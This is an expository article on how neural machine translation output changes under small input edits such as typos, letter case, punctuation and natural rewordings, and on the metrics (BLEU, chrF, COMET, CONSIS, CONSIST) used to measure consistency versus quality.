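# Consistency of machine translation under small input changes, and how it differs from accuracy

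## Translation models and how their output is judged

Machine translation uses software to translate text from one language into another. The software is now almost always a neural network trained on large numbers of translated sentences. Small differences in the input that a human translator would barely notice, such as a typo or a missing capital, can greatly change the network's output. Consistency is the degree to which the translation stays the same despite such differences. It is separate from accuracy, but people easily confuse the two because a typo that changes a translation often makes it worse as well.

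In *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) gave a model the Finnish sentence "Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta", which it translated as "It certainly seems very likely." When they changed one letter, turning *tuntuu* ("seems") into *tumtuu*, which is not a Finnish word, the model wrote "It will probably darken quite probably." "Darken" most likely comes from *tummuu* ("darkens"), which is also one letter away from *tumtuu*. A Finnish reader would still understand the sentence, because m is next to n on the keyboard and nothing else in the sentence concerns light.

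*Quality* is how good a translation is. Researchers judge it by comparing the output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence (here "It certainly seems probable"), or by asking people. The model's first translation is good and its second is nonsense. *Robustness* is how little quality the model loses when someone perturbs the input, which means making a small, defined change to it. Here the loss was nearly total. *Consistency* is how similar the two outputs are to each other, whatever their quality. Judging it requires neither the reference nor any knowledge of Finnish. Here the two English sentences share only the word "It" and the full stop.

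In this example, the misspelled sentence does badly on all three measures, but the measures can disagree. If the model had translated the misspelled sentence as "That does look quite probable", consistency would still be very low, but the translation would be fine. Consistency would be perfect if the model had written about darkness both times, though both translations would be wrong. Robustness can also differ from quality, since a strong model may lose more to typos than a weak one and still translate the misspelled text better because its translations were better to begin with.

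Translators also use "consistency" to mean rendering a term the same way throughout a document. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *North Small Translate*, where they train a model to follow a customer's glossary. Other researchers use it to mean that a chatbot gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages. Neither sense applies here.

### From source sentence to output

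Kocmi and colleagues, who build translation models at Cohere, say the field has almost fully moved to large language models. Niu and colleagues' models were smaller networks that only translated. In such a network, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Many large language models have only a decoder, and the source sentence is part of the text that precedes the translation. Both designs work in subwords, which matters more for a typo than the difference between them.

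A subword is a word piece from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of pieces that a program called a tokenizer has learned from a large body of text. Common words usually have their own piece, and the tokenizer splits rarer ones into several. The network receives only the index number of each piece, not its spelling. If *tuntuu* has its own piece, the typo *tumtuu* won't, and the tokenizer might split it into *tum* and *tuu*. The network then receives two numbers unrelated to the one for *tuntuu*, even though only one letter changed.

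Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, measured how much typing errors increase the number of pieces into which a tokenizer splits each word. In clean English text, the tokenizer of a small English–French model from the OPUS collection produced 1.25 pieces per word. After they replaced letters with neighbours on the keyboard, it produced 2.71. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, the count rose from 1.24 to 2.23. Even deleting letters, which shortens the text, made the sequence of pieces longer. The new pieces are often rare, and a model trained on few examples of them may translate them oddly. Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, misspelled "given" as "guven" in an English sentence about a drug trial, and their baseline model put "Guven", which is not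 a German word, into the German translation.

A model that reads single characters or bytes could avoid the problem, since a typo then changes one item in a long list. Such models run much more slowly, and Peters and Martins call the evidence for their robustness mixed. Their own figures contain some weak evidence in favour of the approach. TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, cuts clean Korean into 6.37 pieces per word, which is not far from reading bytes. When the researchers swapped two letters in every Korean word, the overlap between TowerInstruct's clean and noisy piece sequences was 50 out of 100, compared with 21.6 for OPUS. They did not find the same pattern in the other languages.

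The model writes its output in pieces too, one after another. At each step it computes a probability for every piece in the vocabulary, given the source sentence $x$ and the pieces already written, and the probability of a whole translation $y$ is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} p(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

No computer can check every possible sentence for the highest product of probabilities, so translation software uses a shortcut. The crudest shortcut is to take the most likely piece each time. Beam search keeps several unfinished translations, extends each one, and drops all but the best few. Hsu and colleagues kept five, as did Peters and Martins for most of their models.

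A small change in the input can change which translation the search picks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives "It" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "That" 0.4. The likeliest next word is "certainly" in both cases, with a probability of 0.5 after "It" and 0.9 after "That". A search that always takes the likeliest word starts with "It" and gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A beam of two also follows "That" and gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so "That certainly" ranks first. If a typo elsewhere in the sentence lowers the 0.9 to 0.7, "That certainly" drops to 0.28 and "It certainly" ranks first instead. The translation is still fine, but it starts with a different word, and the rest of the sentence may change too because every later piece depends on the earlier ones.

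Sampling is the other common method, especially with language models. The software draws the next piece at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely pieces. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely piece. Peters and Martins used this setting for GPT-3.5, which matters in a study of typos because, with random draws, a model can translate the same unaltered sentence differently on two runs. Differences between outputs could then come from chance as well as from the typo.

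### Scoring a translation

BLEU, the oldest of the automatic scores in wide use, measures overlap in word sequences. It counts how many of the output's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. This gives four fractions, $p_1$ to $p_4$, and the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $BP$, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. Without the penalty a model could score well by writing only the few words it was sure to get right.

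The Finnish example is short enough to work through by hand. The reference is "It certainly seems probable", and the full stop counts as a word. The third column holds an invented translation that means the opposite of the Finnish sentence.

| Matches with the reference | "It certainly seems very likely." | "It will probably darken quite probably." | "It certainly seems improbable." |
|---|---|---|---|
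| Single words | 4 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs of two | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Runs of three | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Runs of four | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| BLEU | 32 | 8 | 43 |

A single zero would make the whole product zero, so SacreBLEU, the usual program for computing BLEU, replaces the first zero with half a match, the next with a quarter, and so on. For the first column, that gives the fourth root of 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 × 0.5/3, or about 0.32.

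BLEU correctly scores the nonsense well below the good translation, but it scores the sentence with the opposite meaning above the good one, because "improbable" is only one word that doesn't match the reference and "very likely" is two. Many such errors cancel out over a test set of thousands of sentences, where researchers pool the counts before they compute the fractions. For scale, the English–German models of Niu and colleagues scored just under 40 on news text, and their Finnish–English models scored about 24.

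Learned metrics are meant to assess more than a translation's wording. Developers make them by further training a language model on scores that people have given to translations, as *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes. BLEURT compares the output with the reference, while COMET also uses the source sentence. In experiments with typos, errors in the source could therefore affect the COMET score, so Peters and Martins gave COMET the clean source even when the translation came from the misspelled one. The two metrics' scales also differ. Hsu and colleagues report BLEURT scores that are near zero and often negative, while Peters and Martins report COMET scores between 84 and 90 on clean text.

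*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, found that synonyms and paraphrases barely changed COMET's scores, but that COMET handled changes of structure and meaning less well. If that carries over to English, COMET would correct BLEU's overly low score for "very likely" more reliably than its overly high score for "improbable".

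Learned metrics do not always outperform BLEU. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest for metrics, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each one agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better. BLEU scored 0.770 and the 2022 version of COMET 0.709, where 1 is full agreement. The language model GPT-4.1, which the organisers simply asked for a rating, scored 0.849. On single passages, BLEU and COMET were nearly level, and GPT-4.1 trailed both. The organisers had picked unusually hard and long passages, and some of the translation systems had been optimised for high metric scores. On a narrower selection of systems, COMET drew level with BLEU. In Cohere's own tests, Kocmi and colleagues found that a language model matched human ratings better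 than both a newer COMET and a variant of BLEU.

Human judgement takes precedence over automatic scores in the WMT translation contests. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) states that the human ranking will replace its automatic one, and WMT (2026) kept human judges for this year's contest. For most languages in the 2025 round, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then set a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). Their scores are noisy because raters differ in skill, motivation and leniency. The human reference translation is also an imperfect standard, and *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations now beat it on measures of accuracy.

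Measuring consistency avoids part of this problem because it compares a model's outputs only with each other. It still requires a measure of how similar two texts are, very often BLEU, which is too sensitive to surface wording, as the table shows.

### One sentence, many correct translations

Most sentences have more than one correct translation. The reference for the Finnish sentence has "probable" where the model's output has "very likely", and both are right, as "That certainly seems very likely" would be. Sometimes the target language also forces a choice that the source leaves open. Hsu and colleagues gave two of their models a sentence by a learner of English, "Can yo put cites on those?" English "you" doesn't show whether the German should use the formal *Sie* or the informal *du*. One model produced a question with *Sie* about putting citations on something, while the other used *du*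 and asked the person to cite the things in question.

Because a sentence can have many acceptable translations, a very small change can affect which one a model chooses. Hsu and colleagues retrained the same kind of model, changing only the random numbers from which training starts, and about 80% of the translations of the same input came out different. (The similarity between two separately trained versions' translations of the same input is called retraining stability, whereas consistency involves one model and two inputs.) A different set of random numbers is unlikely to have made four in five translations worse, so many of the changes must have replaced one acceptable wording with another, or one flawed wording with another.

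A typo can also change the output by shifting the probabilities slightly, so that one of two nearly tied good wordings overtakes the other. In defining consistency, Niu and colleagues note that a model may keep its quality under a perturbation and still score low on consistency, because a good translation can take diverse forms. Deciding whether a changed output is an error therefore requires a reference translation or a reader who knows both languages.

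## Changing the input, and what the output should then do

A consistency test relies on an assumption about how a change in the source should affect the translation. For a typo, the assumption is that the translation should not change. When the assumption is false, a correct translation fails the test.

According to Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, most earlier work on provoking mistranslations altered the source and measured how much the output changed, without checking whether the altered sentence still meant the same thing. By that standard, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would be a fair perturbation, and a model that translated both correctly would appear to fail badly. Michel and colleagues therefore ask for changes that keep the meaning of the source. Whether this is the right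 requirement, and how to meet it, depends on the type of change.

### Typing errors and letter case

Niu and colleagues misspell each word with a probability of 0.1 by randomly deleting, inserting or substituting a character. A substitute is always a neighbour on the QWERTY keyboard, such as *m* for *n* in *tumtuu*. A 20-word sentence gets two misspellings on average, and about one in eight such sentences gets none. In a separate test, they change the letter case of each sentence with a probability of 0.5, putting it all in capitals, putting it all in lower case, or capitalising the first letter of every word. Hsu and colleagues later reused the misspelling method.

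Japanese needs its own rules because it has no capitals and people don't type its characters one key at a time. The program deletes or repeats each Japanese character with a probability of 0.1. A three-character Japanese word therefore has a 27% chance of being damaged, while an English word of any length has a 10% chance, so the scores for the two languages don't reflect the same amount of noise.

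For both kinds of change, the translation should stay the same except possibly in letter case. A German sentence in capitals may well be translated into an English sentence in capitals, which isn't a mistake, so Niu and colleagues ignore case when they compute BLEU.

The assumption that a typo should leave the translation unchanged fails when the typo produces another real word. On a QWERTY keyboard *t* is next to *r*, so "She lost her cat" can become "She lost her car", and the German translation should then contain *Auto*. A model that still writes *Katze* has either guessed the intended word or mistranslated the sentence, and it gets full marks for consistency either way. People also write one real word for another by mistake. In *MTNT*, a collection of noisy Reddit comments with translations, Michel and Neubig (2018) list the French *tant* ("so much") written for *temps* ("time"), which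 sounds the same. Changing the letter case can also destroy information. In German, *der gefangene Floh* is "the captive flea" and *der Gefangene floh* is "the prisoner fled", but the two are identical in lower case, so the translator has to guess.

Michel and colleagues avoid most accidents of this kind. They swap two neighbouring letters inside a word, leaving the first and last in place, and keep the result only if it is not in the model's vocabulary. *Pourquoi* ("why") becomes *Puorquoi*. If no swap produces an unknown word, they repeat the last letter until the word is unknown. They chose this rule mainly because unknown words do the most damage to models that read whole words, but with a vocabulary of 40,000 words it also stops the change from producing another common word.

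To check whether meaning survived, they asked French speakers to rate 900 pairs of original and altered sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, well written). Of the automatic scores they compared with these ratings, chrF agreed best. It resembles BLEU but measures overlap in short runs of characters instead of words. Its correlation with the French ratings was 0.586, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. Of the pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF score above 78 out of 100. When their program could replace any three words in a French sentence with whatever would most disrupt the model's translation, the altered sentences scored only about 74 against the originals. "Why do this?" could turn into "building do this?", which a model should not translate the same way. Sentences altered by swapping letters scored about 87.

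The comparison somewhat favours letter swaps, because a measure of shared characters will inevitably penalise a two-letter change only lightly. Within the letter-swapped sentences alone, chrF's correlation with the ratings dropped to 0.383.

A method of adding typos can preserve meaning and still produce typos that nobody makes. Niu and colleagues used neighbouring keys on a QWERTY keyboard to make French typos, although most people in France type on a different layout. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that follows the keyboard of each language. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, and it puts more typos into longer words and towards the middle and end of a word. On average, English readers judged 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural,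 but fewer than 5 of 15 from a simpler program that made the same four kinds of typo without regard to the keyboard. The difference was significant in all of the twelve languages except Arabic.

The language models that Zhao and colleagues tested also handled MulTypo's typos better than the cruder ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the models' training text contained similar typos. A result for "typos" therefore holds only for the method used to generate them, and a crude method may make a model look more fragile than its users would find it.

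### Punctuation

Adding a full stop to a source sentence doesn't change its content, but the translation may correctly gain a full stop too, so comparing the two translations directly will mostly detect that added mark. *Pulling Out All The Full Stops* (Jwalapuram, 2023) measured this effect by comparing German sentences with copies that had a full stop added. BLEU fell from 100 to about 90. COMET fell by 7.5 points from 124.7, its score for a perfect match, and by 24.9 points when the added character was a question mark. chrF fell by only 0.3.

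Jwalapuram therefore undid the change in the output before comparing translations. If the translation of the altered sentence ended in a punctuation mark that the first translation lacked, Jwalapuram removed it. When testing deletions, Jwalapuram added the mark back if the new translation had lost it. Adding the same mark to the reference translation would have been simpler, but it would have raised all the scores by giving every sentence one more matching character.

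The study tested the paid translation services of Google, DeepL and Microsoft from German, Japanese and Ukrainian into English. The sentences came from public test sets and were sorted by how they ended. Jwalapuram added a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or, for comparison, a random character to those with no final punctuation (748 German, 956 Japanese and 515 Ukrainian), and deleted the final mark from others. Two translations counted as inconsistent if the chrF score between them was below 75. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent sentences for Google, DeepL and Microsoft, in that order.

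| Change to the source | German | Japanese | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop added | 0.0 / 8.3 / 7.2 | 24.3 / 30.7 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 12.6 / 10.3 |
| Question mark added | 13.5 / 8.3 / 8.7 | 28.0 / 35.8 / 25.4 | 23.9 / 20.8 / 22.1 |
| Random character added | 10.4 / 9.4 / 6.5 | 22.3 / 27.1 / 18.8 | 10.7 / 13.4 / 9.1 |
| Full stop removed | 0.1 / 4.7 / 1.9 | 13.1 / 13.2 / 10.0 | 0.6 / 5.5 / 4.2 |
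| Question mark removed | 18.4 / 23.0 / 17.3 | 34.9 / 29.6 / 19.4 | 21.6 / 24.7 / 25.4 |

On all three services, a full stop disrupted more translations from Japanese than a random character did. Google's figures for full stops in German and Ukrainian are so close to zero that its software may have been standardizing the punctuation before translating, though Jwalapuram did not test this. Average quality barely changed, even when many translations did. When DeepL's translations from Japanese changed substantially in 31% of cases, their average chrF score against the references rose by 0.2.

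Many of the changes were stylistic. The services tended to produce complete sentences when the input ended in a full stop and something like a headline when it didn't, probably because headlines in their training data have no full stop. Google translated a Japanese request as "give me some advice" without a full stop and as "Please give me some advice" with one. Other changes altered the meaning. Google correctly translated a Ukrainian sentence that quoted the proverb about the apple and the tree and ended in three dots. After Jwalapuram deleted one of the dots, Google wrote that the apple "falls far from the apple tree".

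Adding a question mark is harder to undo than adding a full stop. One German instruction was translated into English as "Deauthorize the reader", but with a question mark added it became "Are you deauthorizing the reader?" The second translation is correctly worded as a question, but removing its question mark does not restore the first, so the two count as inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency in the question-mark rows is therefore correct behaviour. Japanese is a partial exception because the particle *ka* already marks a question and the question mark is mostly optional.

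The threshold of 75 also lets real errors through. Microsoft translated a German sentence as "we all have firearms here", but when the full stop was removed, it gave "we have all the firearms here". The two complete translations scored 75.5 and passed. All the translations date from December 2022, so the percentages may not hold for the same services today.

### Errors that people really make

When typos are added artificially, the clean sentence is already available, but when they are natural, someone has to work out what the writer meant to write. *Enabling Robust Grammatical Error Correction in New Domains*, by Napoles, Nădejde and Tetreault, presents GMEG, a collection of 6,000 English sentences with such corrections, built to test grammar checkers. Non-native students wrote 2,000 of the sentences, and native speakers wrote the other 4,000, some in a formal and some in an informal style.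 Hsu and colleagues nevertheless describe the collection as text by learners of English.

GMEG provides four corrections for each faulty sentence. Hsu and colleagues compare the translation of the faulty sentence with the translation of each correction and average the four results. They cannot measure loss of quality this way because GMEG contains no reference translations.

This comparison assumes that the corrected sentence should have the same translation as the faulty one. Often it should, but correcting a sentence partly means interpreting it. One corrector might change "Can yo put cites on those?" to "Can you put citations on those?" and another might prefer "Can you cite those?", and these are likely to have different German translations. Averaging over four corrections makes the result depend less on one person's preferences. It also makes a perfect score impossible whenever the translations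 of the corrections differ from each other, however well the model handles the faulty sentence.

Conversely, MTNT has reference translations but no corrected sources. Michel and Neubig collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese and paid professionals to translate them between English and French and between English and Japanese, in both directions. Each of the four test sets has about 1,000 sentences. They chose unusual comments. An English or French comment qualified only if it contained a word that did not occur in a large body of clean text and at least one of its lines had a very low probability under a statistical model of that text. They then discarded the most extreme cases, such as pictures made of letters.

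The English Reddit comments have 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words, about ten times as many as a standard set of news text (0.21). The French ones have 4.6, compared with 2.8 in news, but the spell-checker behind the French counts seems to have treated names as errors. Niu and colleagues' recipe produces about ten misspellings per 100 words, nearly five times the rate in the English comments. But the comments contain more kinds of noise: slang, emojis, missing words, masked swearing, and other languages mixed in. Michel and Neubig made up a sentence with several of these features, "#nlproc is actualy f\*ing hARD tbh", and gave it to Google Translate in May 2018. The French output meant that #nlproc was "in the process of" doing something, apparently because the software had treated the masked swear word as an ordinary verb ending in *-ing*.

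MTNT has no clean versions of its comments, so there is no second translation to compare. Researchers can use it to measure how well a model translates noisy text, but not how consistent the model is. They often use it to test robustness, though Peters and Martins point out that even the effect of the noise on quality is hard to isolate. Writing clean versions would not fully solve this. "Actualy" has an obvious correction, but "tbh" and "wanna" are choices of tone, and a good French translation of a slangy comment should probably be slangy too. If the comment were rewritten in standard English, its translation should also change.

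### Rewordings that should make no difference

A source sentence can also change without containing any error. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (Bremerman, Ren and May, 2022) begins with the Japanese for "she returned the book to me", *kanojo wa watashi ni hon o kaeshimashita*. A speaker on familiar terms with the listener would end it with the plainer verb form *kaeshita*. A man might replace *watashi* ("me") with the masculine *ore*. A Japanese listener notices these differences, but English has no neat way to express them, so all the versions should have the same English translation.

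They call this *natural asemantic variation* and define it through translation. Take a set $X$ of natural, grammatical sentences in the source language and a set $Y$ in the target language, such that each sentence in one set is a reasonable translation of each sentence in the other:

$$x \Leftrightarrow y \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } y \in Y$$

Any two members of $X$ are then natural asemantic variations of each other for that language pair. A paraphrase does not automatically qualify, since it may need a different translation.

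Whether the output should change can depend on the target language. French speakers can stress the subject of "Je vais à la bibliothèque" ("I am going to the library") by adding *moi*. Written English has no easy equivalent, so the French sentences with and without *moi* should get the same English translation. The two translations should differ if the target language readily marks such emphasis.

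Politeness works the same way. Korean verbs, like Japanese ones, have more and less polite endings. When *kaeshimashita* becomes *kaeshita*, a Korean translation should normally become less polite too. A model that produced identical Korean for both would lose a distinction that readers would notice. A test that carried over from English the assumption that the output should stay the same would count this error as a success.

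Bremerman and colleagues found failures even in translation into English. M2M-100, a multilingual translation model, correctly translated a Portuguese request with *por favor* as "Please don't wake her up now." With *por obséquio*, a rarer phrase for "please", it wrote "For obsession, don't wake her up now." It also translated a Japanese sentence as "This is a type of tomato", but without the subject, which Japanese speakers often omit, it wrote "Species of tomatoes."

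Finding many such failures requires many versions of the same sentence, all approved by people who know both languages. The language-learning app Duolingo already had these, because it grades users' translations against long lists of acceptable answers. In 2020 it released some of these lists as STAPLE, a dataset of more than 3 million sentence pairs. Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues (2020) describe in *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education* how they selected English sentences from courses for speakers of Hungarian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Vietnamese. To avoid outliers, they dropped the 10% of sentences with the most accepted translations and the 10% with the fewest.

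The remaining lists are still long. In the training set, an English sentence has an average of 342 accepted translations in Japanese, 132 in Portuguese and 56 in Vietnamese. Each translation has a weight based on how often learners gave it in October and November 2019. For "is my explanation clear?", the most common Portuguese answer was *minha explicação está clara?*, with a weight of 0.267. The same words with the verb first, *está clara minha explicação?*, had a weight of 0.044.

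Bremerman and colleagues reversed the direction of translation. They used the hundreds of Japanese or Portuguese answers for each English sentence as inputs, and the English sentence as the reference for all of them. They used the data to test models and to train them further. Their Japanese test set has 500 English sentences and about 165,000 Japanese ones.

They expect a robust model to give the same English translation for every version, which is stricter than their own definition. "She gave the book back to me" is also in $Y$, so a model that alternates between it and "she returned the book to me" makes no error. They want uniform output because a translation may be passed to other software, where small variations could cause trouble.

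Reversing the direction also creates a problem that the app didn't have, because a model translating the Japanese answer doesn't see the English prompt. A grader can accept an answer with no subject because the prompt shows who or what the sentence is about. Japanese nouns usually don't show number either, so "They are types of tomato" would be as fair a translation of the shortened tomato sentence as "This is a type of tomato", but the test would count it as inconsistent. Bremerman and colleagues accept that translators could disagree about which sentences are equivalent.

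### Edits that change one part of the meaning

Sometimes the tester changes the meaning on purpose. If "The train leaves at 9:15" becomes "The train leaves at 9:50", the translation must change, and a model that gives the same output for both is wrong about at least one. The tester assumes that only the matching part of the translation should change. A program can check this by looking for the new time in the second translation, replacing the time in both translations with a blank, and comparing what is left. Some automated tools for finding translation errors use such edits.

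A small edit to the source can require changes to several words in the translation because of grammar. Changing "2 houses" to "5 houses" alters only the digit in English, but Russian uses a different form of the noun after each number, so *2 doma* becomes *5 domov*. Changing "Anna arrived" to "Peter arrived" also changes the Russian verb, because its past tense shows the gender of the subject. A test that allowed only the number or the name to change would report both correct translations as errors, but one that allowed any change nearby would miss some real errors, such as a wrong noun next to the right number.

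A program that adds typos can also make an edit of this kind by accident when it alters a number. If "1969" loses a digit and becomes "199", a faithful translation should give the new number. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by exempting numbers from their typos, whether written in digits or in words such as "three" and "hundred". They concede that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, but without the exemption a model could lose marks for correctly using the altered number. Niu and colleagues mention no such exemption.

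## How consistency and quality loss are computed

Testers measure quality loss by scoring the translations of the original and altered sentences against a reference translation, and consistency by scoring the two translations against each other. Researchers use several formulas for each measure, and some have quirks that affect how comparable their results are.

### Loss of quality

The simplest practice is to report a model's BLEU score on noisy text and leave it there. That number mixes how good the model is with how much the noise hurts it. Niu and colleagues separate the two by dividing the score on perturbed input by the score on clean input:

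$$\text{ROBUST} = \frac{\text{TQ}(y'_\delta,\, y)}{\text{TQ}(y',\, y)}$$

Here $y$ is the reference, $y'$ is the translation of the clean sentence, and $y'_\delta$ is the translation of the perturbed one. TQ can be any measure of translation quality, and in this case it is BLEU. A value of 1 means that the perturbation did not lower the score, and 0.9 means that the score fell by a tenth.

Two invented models illustrate the use of ROBUST, the ratio of a model's score on noisy text to its score on clean text. Model 1 falls from 40 BLEU on clean text to 38 on noisy text, a ratio of 0.95. Model 2 scores 37 on both, a ratio of 1. Model 2 is less sensitive to the noise, but model 1 is still the better choice for translating noisy text because it scores higher on it. Choosing by ROBUST alone would lead to the wrong model for that job, so ROBUST should be reported alongside the BLEU scores, not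 in place of them.

The ratio carries the same information as the drop in BLEU divided by the starting score, since

$$\frac{\text{TQ}(y', y) - \text{TQ}(y'_\delta, y)}{\text{TQ}(y', y)} = 1 - \text{ROBUST}$$

Niu and colleagues prefer the ratio to the raw drop because a drop is hard to interpret without the starting score. With about one word in ten misspelled, their baseline English–German model fell from 39.7 to 29.4 BLEU, and their English–Finnish model fell from 20.4 to 15.2. The German model lost about twice as many points, yet both ratios are 0.74. The loss to German and Finnish readers may still differ, because a translation with a BLEU score of 20 isn't half as good as one with a score of 40.

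They describe the ratio as ranging from 0 to 1, but it can exceed 1 if an alteration improves the translation. In Jwalapuram's punctuation tests, for instance, adding a full stop slightly raised DeepL's average score on Japanese.

Hsu and colleagues measure quality with BLEURT and subtract:

$$\text{Robustness} = \text{BLEURT}(y'_\delta,\, y) - \text{BLEURT}(y',\, y)$$

A negative difference means that quality fell. A ratio would not make sense because BLEURT scores can be negative or close to zero. The baseline English–German model scored −0.126 on clean text and lost 0.684 to misspellings, which implies a score of −0.810 on the noisy text. Dividing the noisy score by the clean one gives 6.4, which would look like a large improvement. The English–Russian baseline scored 0.035 on clean text, and its ratio would be about −25.

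The difference avoids such nonsensical results but has no natural scale, so a reader can't tell from "−0.684" alone whether the noisy translations are slightly worse or unusable. It also measures the loss at only one noise level, whereas Peters and Martins test several levels and report the slope of a line fitted to the COMET losses.

All these figures are totals or averages over a test set, so gains on some sentences cancel losses on others. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, looked at single sentences instead. They took sentences containing a number, raised the number by 1 to 5 in both the source and the reference, and recorded how much the BLEU score varied across the versions of each sentence. Since only the number differs, the score should hardly change. On average, the highest and lowest scores for a sentence were about 4 points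 apart, both for a recurrent network and for a Transformer, the design that has largely replaced it. This range is likely to be wider for sentences with more versions, so it can only be compared between sentences with the same number of versions.

### Comparing two outputs

For consistency, Niu and colleagues compute BLEU between the two outputs, once in each direction, and take the harmonic mean. They call the result CONSIS:

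$$\text{CONSIS} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}, \qquad a = \text{BLEU}(y'_\delta,\, y'), \quad b = \text{BLEU}(y',\, y'_\delta)$$

BLEU needs to be computed in both directions because swapping the scored text and the reference can change the score. The number of matching words and word runs stays the same, but BLEU divides it by the total number in the scored text. BLEU also applies a brevity penalty of $e^{1-r/c}$ if the scored text is shorter than the reference, where $c$ is the number of words in the scored text and $r$ is the number in the reference.

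The two Google translations of a Japanese request, "give me some advice" and "Please give me some advice", show the difference.

| | Short one scored against long one | Long one scored against short one |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs of two | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Runs of three | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Runs of four | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.78 | 1 |
| BLEU | 78 | 67 |

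The two directions give scores of 78 and 67, and their harmonic mean is 72. With only one direction, the score would depend on which of the two inputs produced the "Please", which doesn't affect how similar the outputs are. On a large test set, the difference between the two scores is usually smaller because the two sets of translations have nearly the same total length. The difference stays large if the perturbation makes translations systematically longer or shorter.

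*An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Tourni and Wijaya, 2023) applies both of Niu and colleagues' measures to models trained with few or no human translations. Its printed formula for CONSIS compares the translation of the perturbed sentence with the reference, which would measure quality on noisy text. The paper's description of the calculation correctly uses the translations of the original and perturbed sentences, so anyone reusing the measure should follow the description.

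Models with the same quality loss can have different CONSIS scores. *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation* (Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant, 2021) reports both CONSIS and the average change in chrF per sentence. The two measures mostly agreed on which model was best, but not when the perturbation was an unknown character at the end of the sentence. In that test, two models each lost 0.7 points of chrF, but their CONSIS scores were 74 and 87.

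*Exact match* is a cruder measure, the percentage of sentences for which the two outputs are identical. Hsu and colleagues report it alongside two-way BLEU for retraining stability. Two trainings of their English–German baseline had a two-way BLEU of 72.5, but only 14.2% of the translations were identical. For English–Japanese, the figures were 53.6 and 2.1%. Exact match is easy to explain, and it is the right measure if another program will process the translations and any difference could break that program. Otherwise it discards too much information, because it counts a moved comma the same as a translation about the wrong subject.

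Fadaee and Monz use edit distance, the smallest number of subword insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one output into the other. They also record the span of change, which runs from the first position where the outputs differ to the last. This shows whether the differences are in one place or scattered through the sentence.

Researchers made 10,000 altered sentences from German and English news by deleting or inserting a common word, changing a number, or swapping "he" and "she". Such edits should change the translation in only one spot, so the edit distance between the original and new translations should be at most 2. The researchers call a change *major* if both the edit distance and the span from the first difference to the last are above 10, and *minor* if both are below 10. Two small differences at opposite ends of a long sentence are neither. Major changes appeared in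 18% of the recurrent network's translations and 13% of the Transformer's. In one German sentence, changing 43 to 45 turned "a coach with 43 senior citizens as passengers" in the translation into "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

The threshold of 10 is the same for all sentences, so a translation of eight subwords can go completely wrong without counting as a major change. Edit distance also doesn't show whether the edit to the source called for a change in the translation. Fadaee and Monz had annotators look at 400 pairs of source sentences with their translations. The annotators judged that the edit called for 71% of the changes in the recurrent network's output and 68% of those in the Transformer's.

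### Groups of equivalent inputs

CONSIS works with pairs, an original and its altered copy. The Duolingo data has no originals, only groups of sometimes hundreds of sentences that should all have the same translation. Bremerman and colleagues wrote a different measure for it, which they call CONSIST. For a group of $n$ inputs, count how often each distinct output occurs and sort the counts from largest to smallest, $c_1 \ge c_2 \ge \dots \ge c_m$. Then divide each count by its rank, add up the results and divide by $n$:

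$$\text{CONSIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{c_j}{j}$$

Suppose ten inputs produce three different translations, with counts of 6, 3 and 1. The score is (6/1 + 3/2 + 1/3) / 10 = 0.78. If the four inputs that didn't produce the most common translation had each produced a different one, the score would be 0.73, so the score depends on how scattered the minority is as well as its size. In Bremerman and colleagues' example, 1,000 inputs give counts of 750, 200 and 50, and the score is 0.87. Their text calls these counts ratios, but using ratios in the calculation would make the result a thousand times too small. A model's final score is the average over all groups of inputs.

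The lowest possible score is not zero. If ten inputs give ten different translations, each count is 1 and the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.29. This minimum falls as the group grows:

| Inputs in the group | Score if every output is different |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 56 | 0.08 |
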